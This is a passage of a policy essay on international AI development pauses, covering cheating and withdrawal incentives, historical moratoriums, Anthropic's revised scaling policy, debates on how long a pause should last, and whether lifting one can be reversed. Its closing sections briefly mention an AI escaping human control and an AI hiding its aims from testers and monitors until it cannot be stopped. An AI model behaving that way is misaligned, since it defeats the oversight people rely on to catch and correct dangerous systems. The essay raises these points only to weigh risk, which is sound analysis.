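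These dates are not forecasts. The lag and catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the growth in computing power is an assumption. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also a chosen number, and the results depend heavily on it.

In the model, being overtaken, even briefly, also counts as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating, and the dates would not apply.

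The risks in the game are also milder than those in the simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. If the game used that figure, a leader that discovered a breakout would at first prefer waiting to racing, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation would become possible only after 6.1 months, once safety research had made a race more survivable, and would end at month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28 percent risk, cooperation would end almost as soon as it began, at month 0.1. It seems right that chips shorten the time to respond, but the estimate of month 18.9 depends too much on the game's assumptions for a government to plan around it.

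Plan A's five-year freeze is longer than any period in the table. The 31.8-month figure is partly an artefact of the model, because Gan's pause ends at month 36 and the game stops applying shortly before that. With a longer pause, cheaper monitoring would probably keep cooperation possible until about the end of the third year, still well short of five years. Plan A also raises the capability ceiling for both countries together, so they might enter the freeze nearly equal. Neither would then have a lead to protect it while it responded to a violation by the other.

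However, Plan A would place inspectors inside the data centres, and even at month 24 Gan requires monitoring to produce only one finding every 15 months on average. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to computer records, hardware and staff could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. If so, adequate monitoring may cost much less than Gan assumes. The parties could also slow the clock directly by limiting the production of new chips, though this would be expensive for the chip industry.

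### Leaving with notice

A government that leaves openly gives up the advantage of surprise. In Gan's game, it could expect only what it would get from a race, because its rival could give notice of withdrawal the next day. So it would leave openly only if it had come to prefer a race to the pause. A withdrawal clause could make an agreement safer if governments that wanted to resume development used it instead of cheating.

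A withdrawal clause makes governments more willing to sign an agreement, but it also makes leaving easier. A short notice period gives the other parties little time to respond, while a long one may lead a government that wants to leave quickly to cheat instead. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

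| Treaty | Reason required | Notice | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | None | 2 years, ending no earlier than December 31, 1936 | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody |
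| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Extraordinary events | 12 months, or longer if the state is then at war | Nobody |

Under the four later treaties, as under the MIRI draft, each state judges for itself whether such events have occurred. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on March 12, 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two sites it had not declared. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On January 10, 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspectors' agency, it declared that it would be out of the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Many parties still do not accept that it validly left. A country in an AI pause might likewise use the withdrawal clause just as inspectors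 were close to finding a secret programme. The drafters could require a departing country to keep admitting inspectors until its notice expired, and forbid it to count time served under an old notice towards a new one.

A government that wants to build what an AI pause restricts might justify leaving by pointing to threats from countries outside the pause. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for similar reasons, though Russia had not broken it. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and President George W. Bush argued that it prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". The United States gave notice on December 13, 2001, and left six months later. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty. Still, the Anti-Ballistic Missile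 Treaty had lasted 30 years with an exit clause that either side could have used at any time.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of five naval powers. Under Article XXIII, any party could end it for all five by giving two years' notice, but no earlier than the end of 1936. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the end of 1936. The treaty was then less than 13 years old, though Finke describes this as the end of a 24-year period.

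The two years of warning gave everyone time to prepare. Japanese designers began work in 1934 on what became the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the treaty's 35,000-ton limit, and shipbuilders laid its keel in November 1937. Finke considers the treaty relatively successful and cites it as a reason not to allow early withdrawal from an AI agreement if no country outside the agreement could catch up. His assessment may be too generous, since he also notes that several parties had broken the treaty's terms or its spirit, and a government that is barred from leaving a treaty early can still violate it.

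A government can also stop complying without formally leaving. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, accusing the United States of violations, although the treaty had no provision for suspension.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain once paused nuclear testing without a signed agreement. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He stressed in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that a suspension was not itself disarmament and would matter only if it led to further agreements, so the value of complying depended on a treaty that had not yet been written.

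Negotiations opened in Geneva on October 31, and the Soviet Union tested again within days. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) protested and said that the United States was no longer bound by its offer to suspend testing but would hold off on tests for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. The moratorium survived its first week because the American government chose to tolerate a breach. This was easier to do because a few more tests would not change the balance of power.

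The negotiators struggled most with how to detect underground explosions. The Soviet Union had accepted a monitoring system in August 1958, somewhat to the Americans' surprise. But according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter said in late 1959 that experts had judged the system's ability to detect underground tests largely from a single explosion. Data from further American tests in October 1958 suggested that underground explosions would be harder to identify than the experts had thought, which made a treaty that had seemed close look more distant.

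Pressure to resume nuclear testing grew within the United States. According to TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*, Americans hardly debated the suspension during its first year. Then Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for the country to resume testing, perhaps underground, saying it must not fall behind.

The United States had extended its promise not to test nuclear weapons to the end of 1959. On December 29, Eisenhower announced that the promise would lapse two days later (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). He said the country considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any resumption in advance. Meanwhile, it would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did so first. After that, each side refrained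 mainly because it did not want to be the first to resume.

France had not promised to stop testing nuclear weapons. It exploded its first in the Algerian desert on February 13, 1960, and three more by April 1961. Because France was an American ally, the Soviet government could claim that the West was still testing, and it warned that French tests might force the Soviet Union to resume its own. The same could happen in an AI pause if a company in an allied country kept training larger models. The rival government might suspect that the results were being shared, or use the company's training as an excuse to leave the pause.

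In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. The Soviet government announced the decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb on September 1. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing on September 15 but did not begin a new series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

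Both sides could detect large explosions in the atmosphere without inspectors, so they could easily tell whether the nuclear test moratorium was holding. But they could not see each other preparing for the next series of tests. In March 1962 President Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Preparation may also be hard to see during a pause on AI development, since a company could design a training run and collect the data for it long before using any chips that an inspector was watching.

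Still, the moratorium held for almost three years without a written text or agreed inspections, far longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events, but it had to give three months' notice, so a government could no longer resume the banned tests with only a few days' warning.

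### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Companies have faced the same incentives. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the development of more capable models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. It added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

As of May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security fell short, but a footnote in its policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

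On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the unconditional promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy attributes this to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had "not yet arisen". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

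Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition in a post explaining the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, it had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules. And some of the requirements for future models might be impossible for one company to meet. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. The company dropped its promise before having to keep it, partly because the exit condition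 looked unreachable.

Anthropic's remaining commitment is conditional. It will delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes the lead is significant. It will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. This makes Anthropic similar to a player in Gan's game who is willing to pause if the other does. But Anthropic itself judges whether either condition holds, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. If a rival is waiting for similar evidence about Anthropic, both companies could keep racing even if each would prefer to stop.

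In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats that the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic later decided to delay training its next model, which shows that this freedom has some practical value. But rivals and governments can't plan around a pause that a company might not begin.

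GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that safety policies like Anthropic's were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

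Anthropic followed its own procedure, under which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust. Nobody outside the company had to agree, and the new version took effect the day Anthropic announced it, whereas North Korea claimed to have given three months' notice before leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

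## Why a pause might be extended long after it has done its job

Cheating and withdrawal end a pause too early, but a pause that survives both can continue after it has achieved its purpose because nobody ends it. The best-known warning about this is Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), written for an online debate about whether to pause AI. (He is not the Barnett who helped write the MIRI draft.) He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. By advanced AI he meant systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

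### Barnett's argument

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moratoriums on technologies tend either to end quickly, like the one on recombinant DNA, or to become indefinite bans, like those on human cloning.
2. Governments can extend a pause that they meant to be short. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.
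3. Governments may demand proof that AI is safe before they lift the pause. Because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, developers may be unable to provide proof for decades, perhaps centuries.
4. Lifting a long pause could cause a sudden jump in capability. People would see this coming, so they might keep putting it off.
5. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, would help to keep the pause in place.
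6. Only a very strong global authority, probably a world government with intrusive surveillance, could hold a pause for more than a few decades. Such a government might last for centuries, and its citizens might come to see a lack of progress as natural.
7. A temporary pause could therefore become indefinite, and conceivably permanent.

Barnett adds that regulators can produce the same result without declaring a moratorium. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has barely changed since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules.

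He does not consider a permanent pause particularly plausible and told readers that he had not called even an indefinite one "very likely". But he thinks the chance is high enough to be a reason not to campaign for a pause without saying when it should end.

### Objections to each premise

The division into short moratoriums and indefinite bans depends on the choice of cases. Barnett counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among those that became bans, but it collapsed in 1961, and the 1963 treaty was a new agreement. He counts the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research among the short ones, but it lasted more than three years, and another suspension followed in 2025. The WTO's moratorium on digital duties fits neither group, since it lasted most of 27 years and then lapsed. Nobody has a complete list of technology moratoriums, so the share that become permanent is unknown.

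Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after Fukushima is a weaker example of an extended pause than it looks, because it led back to an older policy that many voters had supported for years. An earlier government had already decided to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident.

The premise about proof holds only if governments insist on proof instead of accepting a safety case. The wording of the exit clause matters a great deal, because a vague condition such as "broad scientific consensus" would let opponents of AI insist on something close to proof. One reader of Barnett's essay thought a pause of several decades would be worth having if it gave even a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure that AI was safe.

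Fear of a sudden jump is also a reason to lift the pause soon, because the jump gets bigger the longer everyone waits. Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the limits gradually. Barnett expects they might do this very slowly, and treats the result as similar to an indefinite ban. That comparison seems hasty, since people would start to benefit from better AI after the first step.

Workers who fear for their jobs might well defend a pause for longer than safety requires. But some of the richest companies in the world would have strong reasons to want it lifted. Human cloning never had such a powerful lobby, because few companies expected to make much money from it.

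The premise about world government creates a problem for Barnett's own conclusion. He estimates that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. He thinks that even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, hardware progress could cancel the increase within a decade. If he is right, a pause would be very hard to maintain for long and therefore unlikely to become permanent. One reader objected that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule to preserve it. Another expected that once development had moved to the most permissive countries, the others would feel pressure to resume.

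Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that governments have grown larger and more powerful for two centuries. He is right that totalitarian government is not far-fetched. But today's autocracies compete with other countries, and he does not explain why rival governments would merge to suppress a technology that each of them wants.

A third reader imagined a milder way to maintain a pause for two centuries, using strong norms against building advanced AI and monitoring only specialised hardware. If this worked, an indefinite pause would be more likely than Barnett's critics think, but also much less terrible than he fears.

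### Why nobody may want to lift it

An official who lifts a pause too early can expect more blame than one who lifts it too late. The cautious official in the earlier example should lift the pause once the chance of danger is below 1 percent. Suppose the public would blame this official for all the harm from lifting the pause too early but for only a hundredth of the harm from lifting it too late. To avoid blame, the official would then wait until the chance was below about 0.01 percent.

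This reasoning applies more to moderate disasters than to the worst ones. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame the official. Fear of blame might therefore make governments too cautious about an AI that could cause a large cyberattack, but do little to make them careful about extinction.

The harm from waiting is also hard to see. About 60 million people die each year, and better AI might eventually save many of them, but nobody can tell which ones, so their families will not organise against a pause. Investors in AI companies, however, would know what they were losing and whom to complain to, so a pause would have much better-organised opponents than most restrictions do.

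Some companies might gain from the pause. If a company's model is already at the limit, no competitor can lawfully release a better one. Governments with a lead might like to freeze that lead for the same reason. But a leading company probably expects to keep its lead, and may prefer to sell a better model. It would have most reason to defend the pause if its rivals were about to overtake it.

Organisations often outlast the problems they were created to solve. The March of Dimes, an American charity, began by fighting polio and turned to birth defects after vaccines had nearly eliminated the disease in the United States. Few people object when a charity does this, but an AI inspectorate that found a new purpose would still have the power to stop other people's work. Its staff would also lose their jobs if the restriction ended.

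Decision-makers may also procrastinate. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares a government that keeps postponing the launch of superintelligence to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. This could happen even if everyone is rational. The people in charge are seldom very old or very ill, so it may suit them to wait a few decades. By then, other healthy people will have replaced them, with their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, and worries more about it happening under a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion.

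A pause could continue even if every government wanted to end it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that reviewers need access to a developer's secrets to judge whether its next model is safe. Within one country, a neutral regulator can read them. In an international agreement, the United States would expect any Chinese reviewer to pass its secrets to Beijing, and China would fear the same of American reviewers. Unless they found reviewers both trusted, nobody could approve the next step, and under a treaty like the MIRI draft the pause would stay in force.

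### How long is too long?

Whether a pause has outlasted its purpose depends on how much safety another year would add and how much harm the delay would do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the 1990s, weighs the two for people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

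In his basic model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live, so he sets their yearly risk of death, *m*₀, at 1/40. After a successful launch it would fall to *m*₁ = 1/1,400, roughly the risk of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch today or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. When people can wait, let *p* be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let safety research reduce it at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that maximises life expectancy is then

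*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, people should wait until the yearly gain in safety is no longer worth the yearly deaths. The formula gives these waits:

| Chance of catastrophe today | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
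| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If safety research progresses very slowly, that mostly favours launching at once, because waiting achieves so little. Bostrom's most important refinement is that safety research would probably go fastest just after developers had a dangerous system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years.

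In the model from *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, if the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 percent. The acceptable risk is this high because the model leaves out people who have not been born. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom, replying to critics on the forum LessWrong, said he would not defend the paper's perspective as the correct one, only as one component of a more plausible view.

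How long to wait also depends on the yearly risk of death. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure of 2.5 percent is too high, because only about 0.75 percent of people die each year. Bostrom's figure has some basis, since people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but Carlsmith's is better for a pause of a few years. With Carlsmith's figure, the launch in the example would wait until the risk from launching had fallen to about 6 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, that would take about 20 years instead of 9.4, though aging would make the true wait somewhat shorter.

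Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, also gives a lot of weight to future generations. For them, the main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, might destroy civilisation first, a risk he puts at about 0.1 percent a year. A pause is then worth continuing as long as each year reduces the danger from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. If people also care about deaths in the meantime, that threshold rises to as much as 1 point. He expects research to reduce the danger this quickly for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

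Unlike the exit conditions in current proposals, one could depend on how much further delay would reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is stuck at 2 percent and another year of research would lower it by only 0.05 points. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should then lift the pause, even though a 2 percent risk is frightening. If the chance were 0.5 percent and falling by 0.3 points a year, the same person should wait. Carlsmith warns against very high absolute standards, such as formal proof, for this reason. But experts who disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred can't measure a change of 0.05 points, so this test would be more useful as a question for periodic reviews than as a legal condition.

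Carlsmith doubts that governments could hold a pause for decades, because algorithms keep improving. At the rate of progress he cites, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. He would prefer restrictions that apply again at each level of capability, with standards that could be loosened if unapproved projects were catching up.

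People who welcome decades of delay also have a strong argument. If humanity survives, it may last for millions of years, so waiting another fifty would use up only a tiny part of the future that extinction would eliminate. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile for a utilitarian if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that today's researchers are not clever enough to align a superintelligence, so the two would use the time to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade unless researchers can copy minds into computers.

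Barnett replies that the 2003 argument treats the people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a long delay would leave humanity's values unchanged. Some other catastrophe could also happen during the delay. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that risk for humanity as a whole and finds that accepting a few percent of AI risk could easily be a rational gamble.

A few people would never fully lift the restrictions. One participant in the debate with Barnett wanted permanent oversight of any system not rigorously shown to be safe. Anthony Aguirre, whose proposal Carlsmith discusses, would give up on AI that is at once general, autonomous and highly capable, and build powerful tools instead. His proposal is the best case for a permanent ban, because people would lose much less by forgoing superintelligence if such tools could cure most diseases. Bostrom's calculations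 partly support this case. In his model, people who cared a lot about the future would be willing to wait a long time for superintelligence if death rates fell sharply without it. Carlsmith suspects that the tools would deliver less than Aguirre hopes, and he expects that someone would eventually evade any permanent ban.

### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted in 1982 to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Under its *Amendments to the Schedule*, the IWC would assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and consider setting other limits. The limits would stay at zero unless three-quarters of the voting members agreed to change them.

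The IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, an account that runs to 2006, gives two different reasons why members voted for the moratorium on commercial whaling. Scientists did not have good enough information to set safe catch limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. More research could fill the gaps in the science, but it could not settle the moral disagreement.

Scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catch limits from poor data, and the International Whaling Commission accepted it in 1994. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* reported that the whaling moratorium was perhaps less than a year from ending.

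But members had also agreed that whaling should not resume without an inspection system. They had good reason to want one, since Russian scientists revealed in the early 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 more whales than they had reported. Negotiators then spent twelve years on the details. In 2001 they still disagreed about how many observers to use, how to track the ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay.

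In 2004 the IWC's chair proposed a compromise under which whaling would resume, but only in national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments objected to linking the adoption of an inspection scheme to lifting the moratorium, because they wanted to be able to keep the ban even after all the safeguards were in place. A year later, Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium, and lost by 23 votes to 29, with 5 abstentions. By 2006 the talks had reached an impasse.

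Japan would have lost the vote even if it had needed only a simple majority instead of three-quarters. Most of the countries that voted against Japan had no whaling industry, so they lost almost nothing from the moratorium.

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that the International Whaling Commission (IWC) never properly considered modifying its moratorium on commercial whaling, although it was legally obliged to do so by 1990. IWC members opposed to whaling could answer that the text required them to consider new limits, not to adopt them. Japan left the IWC on June 30, 2019, and planned to resume commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, according to its statement to the IWC's scientists (Japan 2020).

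Governments that had always opposed killing whales did not change their reasons for supporting the moratorium, and no number of whales would have persuaded them to end it. Britain still calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* (2026), and better counts of whales cannot answer that objection. Any government that voted for the moratorium because the science was uncertain, and then found new reasons to keep it, changed its conditions for ending it. The records do not show how many governments belonged to each group.

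An openly permanent ban would have needed a three-quarters majority, but opponents of whaling needed only a little over a quarter of the votes to keep the moratorium. Because the moratorium stayed in place by default, they got something close to a permanent ban without ever winning a vote for one. The three-quarters rule has also worked against them. In October 2026 a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short, Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reported.

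At that meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution that opened a path back to commercial whaling. On the last day its supporters gave up, and the moratorium survived, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026). The delegates did agree on measures about stranded whales and collisions with ships. Governments founded the commission in 1946 to regulate whaling, but it now spends much of its time on conservation.

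This is the best historical support for Barnett, but the moratorium has never been complete. Norway filed a legal objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later, according to EBSCO. It still hunts whales, though its government plans a bill that could end the practice. The three countries that most wanted to hunt whales all do so. The moratorium still protects most whales, but an AI pause would be useless if the countries that most wanted to build superintelligence went ahead. Whale meat is also a small business, so governments could let the moratorium continue without deciding whether to end it. It is hard to imagine them being so relaxed about AI.

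### New nuclear plants in California

A 1976 California law stopped the state from approving new nuclear power plants until its Energy Commission could find that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. The law exempted plants already under way. In 1978 the commission concluded that no such method was available, and the condition remains unmet.

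Neither California nor the power companies could meet the condition themselves. Congress promised in 1982 that the federal government would begin taking waste from commercial reactors by 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. The country still has no permanent repository for that waste.

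The US Supreme Court upheld California's pause on new nuclear plants in 1983 because it accepted that the state's concern was economic. Plants that ran out of room for their waste might have to shut down, which would be very expensive for customers. Within a few years, power companies began to store old fuel in steel and concrete casks beside their reactors. They can keep adding casks, so the danger of a forced shutdown has largely gone. The pause stayed because the law required permanent disposal, and casks are not permanent. People who worry about leaving the waste to future generations would still defend that requirement, but the court upheld the law for a different purpose.

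Other states passed similar laws and later gave them up:

| State | Year of law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1983 | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | In 2017, the state began to accept a plan for storing the waste instead of permanent disposal |
| Illinois | 1987 | A 2023 law allowed small reactors from 2026, and a law signed in January 2026 ended the ban on large ones |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Repealed in 2022 |

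None of these states waited for a permanent repository. They changed their laws because they wanted reliable power without carbon emissions, or hoped to attract companies developing smaller reactors. California's law was still in force at the end of 2025, and a bill introduced that year to exempt small reactors had not passed. In 2022, the state had voted to keep its last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, open longer because it needed the electricity.

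These repeals are evidence against the idea that a moratorium will last indefinitely if it isn't lifted quickly. They came after 26 to 39 years, and a legislature could pass them by an ordinary majority, whereas the IWC's members could not lift the whaling moratorium that way. For much of that time, hardly anyone wanted to build a reactor in the United States, so few people had a reason to fight the bans. By contrast, companies would want to build more powerful AI from the first day of a pause.

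Kentucky's change is the most useful example for an AI pause. Its legislators decided that safe storage was enough and wrote that into the law. A similar problem could arise if an AI treaty required a complete explanation of how a model works, and researchers then found another way to make models safe. The parties would need a way to replace the condition, and they would have to show that the replacement dealt with the original danger. Otherwise companies could use the same procedure to remove a condition they had merely failed to meet.

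## Whether the lifting of a pause can be undone

If Kentucky's legislators decided they had relaxed their nuclear law too early, they could restore the old version. Little would have happened in the meantime, because a reactor takes years to build. A government that lifted a pause on AI too early could also restore its old law, but by then a company might have trained a dangerous model, and restoring the law would not delete it.

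Governments can end a pause if they have enough votes. To restore it afterwards, they need a new agreement or a clause that makes one unnecessary. Whether they can undo what people did while the pause was lifted depends less on the law than on what people built and who has copies of it.

### What governments could take back

| What happens after the lifting | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
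| Companies get licences for large training runs | Yes, by withdrawing the licences |
| Companies get access to more chips | Mostly, if inspectors know where the chips are |
| A company trains a model but does not release it | Yes, unless someone has stolen a copy |
| A company sells access to a model on its own computers | Yes, though its customers lose the service |
| A company publishes a model's weights | No, because anyone may have copied them |
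| Researchers discover better training methods | No |
| Businesses and governments come to depend on new systems | Slowly and at great expense |
| An AI escapes human control | Probably not |

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw models it hosted. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models at the time, because of a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models for everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, Lawfare). The withdrawal lasted twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). If Anthropic had published the models' weights, the order would not have affected copies that others had already downloaded.

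Chips could come with a similar control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit that checks whether the chip has a valid licence, using a key the manufacturer builds permanently into the hardware. One of its calculations assumes two new licences a day for each protected part of the chip. On that schedule, a regulator who stopped issuing licences could shut down a data centre within about a day. This would work only for chips made with the circuit, so governments would have to require it well before they lifted a pause.

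Methods are much harder to contain. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the American lead. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains that American laboratories have proven, and read about promising techniques in blog posts. Spies can steal the rest. If governments lifted a pause for a year and then restored it, they could not take back what developers had learned that year.

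Dependence on new systems need not prevent a pause from being restored because, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, companies could stop building more powerful AI while everyone kept using existing models. But the models in use would be more capable than when the first pause began. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows, from the danger of keeping existing models in use. A pause stops only the training, so a second pause could be more dangerous than the first, even with the same text.

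### The value of being able to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that putting off an irreversible decision can be worthwhile even when acting now looks better on average. Suppose a government is considering damming a valley. The dam would be worth 10 if work began today and 9 if it began in a year. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 18, because of rare wildlife, or nothing, and a survey would reveal which within a year.

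Damming the valley today yields 10, and promising never to dam it yields 9 on average. Waiting for the survey yields 13.5, because the government can then keep the valley if it is worth 18 and build the dam if it isn't. The extra 3.5 over damming today is the option value of waiting. It would vanish if engineers could easily remove the dam and bring the wildlife back, or if nobody did the survey.

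The same reasoning applies to a pause. Suppose a year's delay is a loss of 1, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, and a year of research has a 0.4 probability of exposing an unsafe design. Let *q* be the probability that lifting the pause is unsafe. Lifting it today has an expected loss of 1,000*q*. Waiting a year, and then lifting it unless researchers have found a flaw, has an expected loss of 1 + 600*q*. Waiting is better when 400*q* exceeds 1, that is, when *q* is above 0.25 percent.

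Each year that researchers look for a flaw and find none should make people more confident. An official who initially put the chance of danger at 2 percent would lower it to about 1.2 percent after one such year and 0.7 percent after two. If research stayed equally productive, the estimate would take five years to fall below 0.25 percent.

If lifting the pause is partly reversible, governments would have some chance of noticing the danger and stopping development before a catastrophe. If we ignore the expense of stopping again, the threshold changes as follows.

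| Chance of stopping in time after an unsafe lifting | Average loss from an unsafe lifting | Waiting pays if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 25% |

If the chance of stopping again in time were 90 percent, the same official would lift the pause at once instead of waiting five years. People who want development to resume therefore have a strong reason to want reversibility, because the easier it is to stop again, the less evidence they should need before starting.

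The table assumes that research during a pause and monitoring after it catch different flaws. If monitoring caught every flaw that a year of research could expose, waiting would achieve almost nothing. But an AI that hid its aims until it could no longer be stopped might get past both the research and the monitoring. A 90 percent chance of stopping in time seems plausible for a model that helps criminals, but much too high for one that deceives its testers.

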